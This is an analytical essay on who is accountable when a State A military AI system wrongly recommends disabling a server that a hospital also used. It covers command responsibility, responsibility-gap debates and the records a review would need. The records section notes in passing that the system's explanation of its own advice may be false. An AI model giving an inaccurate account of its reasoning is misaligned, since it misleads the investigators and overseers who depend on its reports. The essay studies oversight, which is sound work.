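Command responsibility is a rule of criminal law that covers crimes by subordinates, not everything that goes wrong under a commander. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to control them properly. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister. The text in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, a legal database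 page, requires that they knew or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes.

Both tests require an underlying crime, and there may be none here. War crimes can occur only in armed conflict, which had not begun. Even in wartime, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, and nobody in State A knew about the hospital. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, note that the court's general rules on the mental element do not cover recklessness. A leader can commit the separate crime of aggression, but that requires a manifest violation of the UN Charter, and disabling one server would hardly qualify.

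Buchan and Tsagourias want to extend command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons by treating the weapon as a subordinate. Soldiers make their own decisions within limits that commanders set through training, orders and supervision. Commanders set similar limits on a weapon by technical means, so they should have to prevent its violations too. The analogy gives commanders a good reason to test and supervise such weapons. It is less clear what crime the weapon would have committed, since most war crimes require a guilty mind. The proposal would also do little to settle who is responsible for State A's system, which only gave advice.

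*Duty of Commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that a commander can break the law of armed conflict without committing a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. American investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but did not classify the attack as a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, including removal from command, and none faced criminal charges.

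State A's operation may be even less likely to count as a crime. Nobody died in the hospital, and a court might find the operation lawful if it rejected the sovereignty argument. The operation was still reckless, because the commander risked a wider conflict on evidence that did not meet State A's own standard. Orders, military discipline and politics may be the only remaining ways to deal with that recklessness.

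Military discipline and political accountability both have limits. Discipline works best if the commander broke a specific order. If the standard of "very likely sabotage" was only a guideline, the commander can say that it allowed exceptions, so State A should write its standards of evidence into its orders. Discipline also doesn't apply to ministers, who answer to parliament and voters. When an operation is secret, voters may never learn about it, and a parliamentary committee with access to classified records may be the only outside body able to ask who approved it.

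### The responsibility gap and its critics

Some philosophers think AI creates a deeper problem than the limits of criminal law. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias assumed that people are responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may change its behaviour in use in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

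Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that programmers can't fairly be blamed if they disclosed the weapon's limits and it later made choices they did not foresee. Blaming commanders for choices they did not control would also be unfair, and punishing a machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

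One reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to use an unpredictable machine. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that armed forces already divide responsibility along the chain of command, and that those who set the conditions in which an autonomous weapon acts should share responsibility for what it does. This argument works well when the danger was foreseeable, as it was for a search that missed one shared server in eight, but less well when no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

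Another answer is to hold institutions responsible. The defence ministry bought the system, failed to pass on the test results and decided how often to use it. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person was at fault. States have not adopted such liability. It would compensate victims without a search for a guilty officer, but taxpayers would pay, so the people who made the mistakes might have little reason to change.

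Human errors can leave the same kind of accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes the gap as the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible when they had little or no control over a weapon. The paper responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares such cases with honest human mistakes, for which a soldier may also escape criminal liability. The Kunduz attack supports Heller's comparison, since nobody faced charges there either. But an AI system can repeat one error across thousands of decisions, so the same gap could affect many more people.

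None of these arguments fits State A exactly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) shows that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with machines that act unpredictably, but State A's system recommended a target, and several people then had the chance to refuse it.

State A's difficulty is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The harm might not have happened if the purchasing office had forwarded the test results, the commander had followed up the note, or the adviser had asked one more question. Each can be fully responsible for a separate failure, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame among them until each share is too small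 to matter.

### Blame on the operator

The operator is the easiest person to blame because they pressed the key after seeing a warning. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person barely controlled it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

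Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had misleading instruments, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The Air France autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the automation and trained the pilots in ways that made those mistakes more likely.

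Operators do have legal duties. In IIHL's *Sanremo Roundtable Principle Precaution* (2021), a speaker argues that anyone with both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions has a duty to take them. The speaker rejects some states' declarations that certain precautions are a matter only for higher levels of command. The duty usually lasts until the attack takes place, and sometimes continues during it.

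State A's operator had the authority to halt the operation, but whether the operator could do so in practice depends on the content of the warning and the controls available. If the warning named a hospital and a single key would have stopped the operation, 40 seconds was enough, and letting it continue was a serious failure. If it read "traffic anomaly 0.71", and similar warnings had appeared in most earlier operations without consequence, few operators would have halted the operation. In that case the fault lies mainly with those who designed the warning and the supervisors who let such warnings become routine.

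Responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become faster. A Modern War Institute article describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Having a person monitor the system does not close this gap if that person has no time to understand the situation, and it may only provide someone to blame afterwards.

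### Responsibility and function

State A's system helped to cause the harm. Its function was to find targets and report who else used them, and it performed that function badly. The system is responsible in the sense that a brake is responsible for stopping a car, which doesn't imply moral blame.

An agent is responsible in the fuller sense only if it understands what it is doing, recognises reasons against doing it and can answer for its choice. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that language models only imitate these abilities. They worry that people who mistake the imitation for judgement will treat the system as able to bear responsibility, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook".

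In 2021 the philosopher Christian List argued that an AI system could in principle be responsible if it could make moral judgements and control its actions in light of them. He compared AI systems with companies and states, which many people hold responsible although they have no single mind. State A does not have to settle whether List is right, because calling its system responsible would not repair the harm. The system has no money to compensate the hospital, and it cannot resign. State A could retrain it or withdraw it from service, but people would have to make that decision and check that it worked.

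Making software "responsible" for a task can still be useful, as Srinivasan and colleagues found with teams of AI agents. State A could assign an agent to check every target server for hospital systems and make a named officer answerable for the agent's work.

### Records for a later review

An investigator can't judge what people knew and controlled without records from the time. Each of the following would help settle a different question about the hospital.

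| Record | Question it could settle |
|---|---|
| The data that the system received, with times | Did they show the server's other customers? |
| The model version, settings and instructions | Can investigators reproduce the recommendation? |
| Everything that appeared on each person's screen | Did the minister see "no other users" or a probability? |
| Advice that staff rejected | Did the analyst's note reach the commander? |
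| Reasons that people wrote before acting | Why did the commander not wait? |
| The times of warnings and attempts to stop | Did the operator have a real chance to halt the operation? |

Investigators need the same model version that the commander used, because suppliers often update their systems and a newer version might give different advice. With a preserved copy, they could run the same inputs 100 times. If the system recommended disabling the server in only four runs, the commander acted on an unusual answer, which repeated runs would probably have revealed. If it did so in 95 runs, the weakness was consistent, and testers should have found it before the crisis. Investigators should not rely on the system's explanation of its advice, because it may be false.

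State A should require officers to give reasons for accepting the AI's advice as well as for rejecting it. Rejected advice is easily lost because the final plan doesn't use it. But if State A keeps records only when officers overrule the AI, it will encourage them to accept whatever the AI recommends. Overruling good advice would leave written evidence of an officer's mistake, while an officer who accepted bad advice could blame the system.

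State A also needs a copy of the records on a network the intruders can't reach. An AI agent that deletes itself after an operation, like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, must first send its log somewhere safe. Someone outside the chain of command should be able to read all the records, because the commander's superiors may have approved the practices that failed.

Reviewers who know that a hospital lost its records will think the analyst's note was a clearer warning than it seemed at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. State A could give some reviewers the files on this operation mixed with files on operations that ended well, remove the outcomes from all of them, and ask which decisions were unreasonable. This would also uncover careless decisions that happened to do no harm.

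State A may want to show other governments part of the record. The analyst's note and the faulty search result would be good evidence to State C, and perhaps to State B, that the harm to the hospital was an accident. They would also reveal how State A chooses its targets, so officials should decide before a crisis which records they could release. Officials should also keep the records for a long time, since the United States and Iran took almost eight years to settle the claims over Flight 655. Many suppliers would withdraw an AI model long before that much time had passed, so State A's contract should give it the right to keep a working copy of the model.
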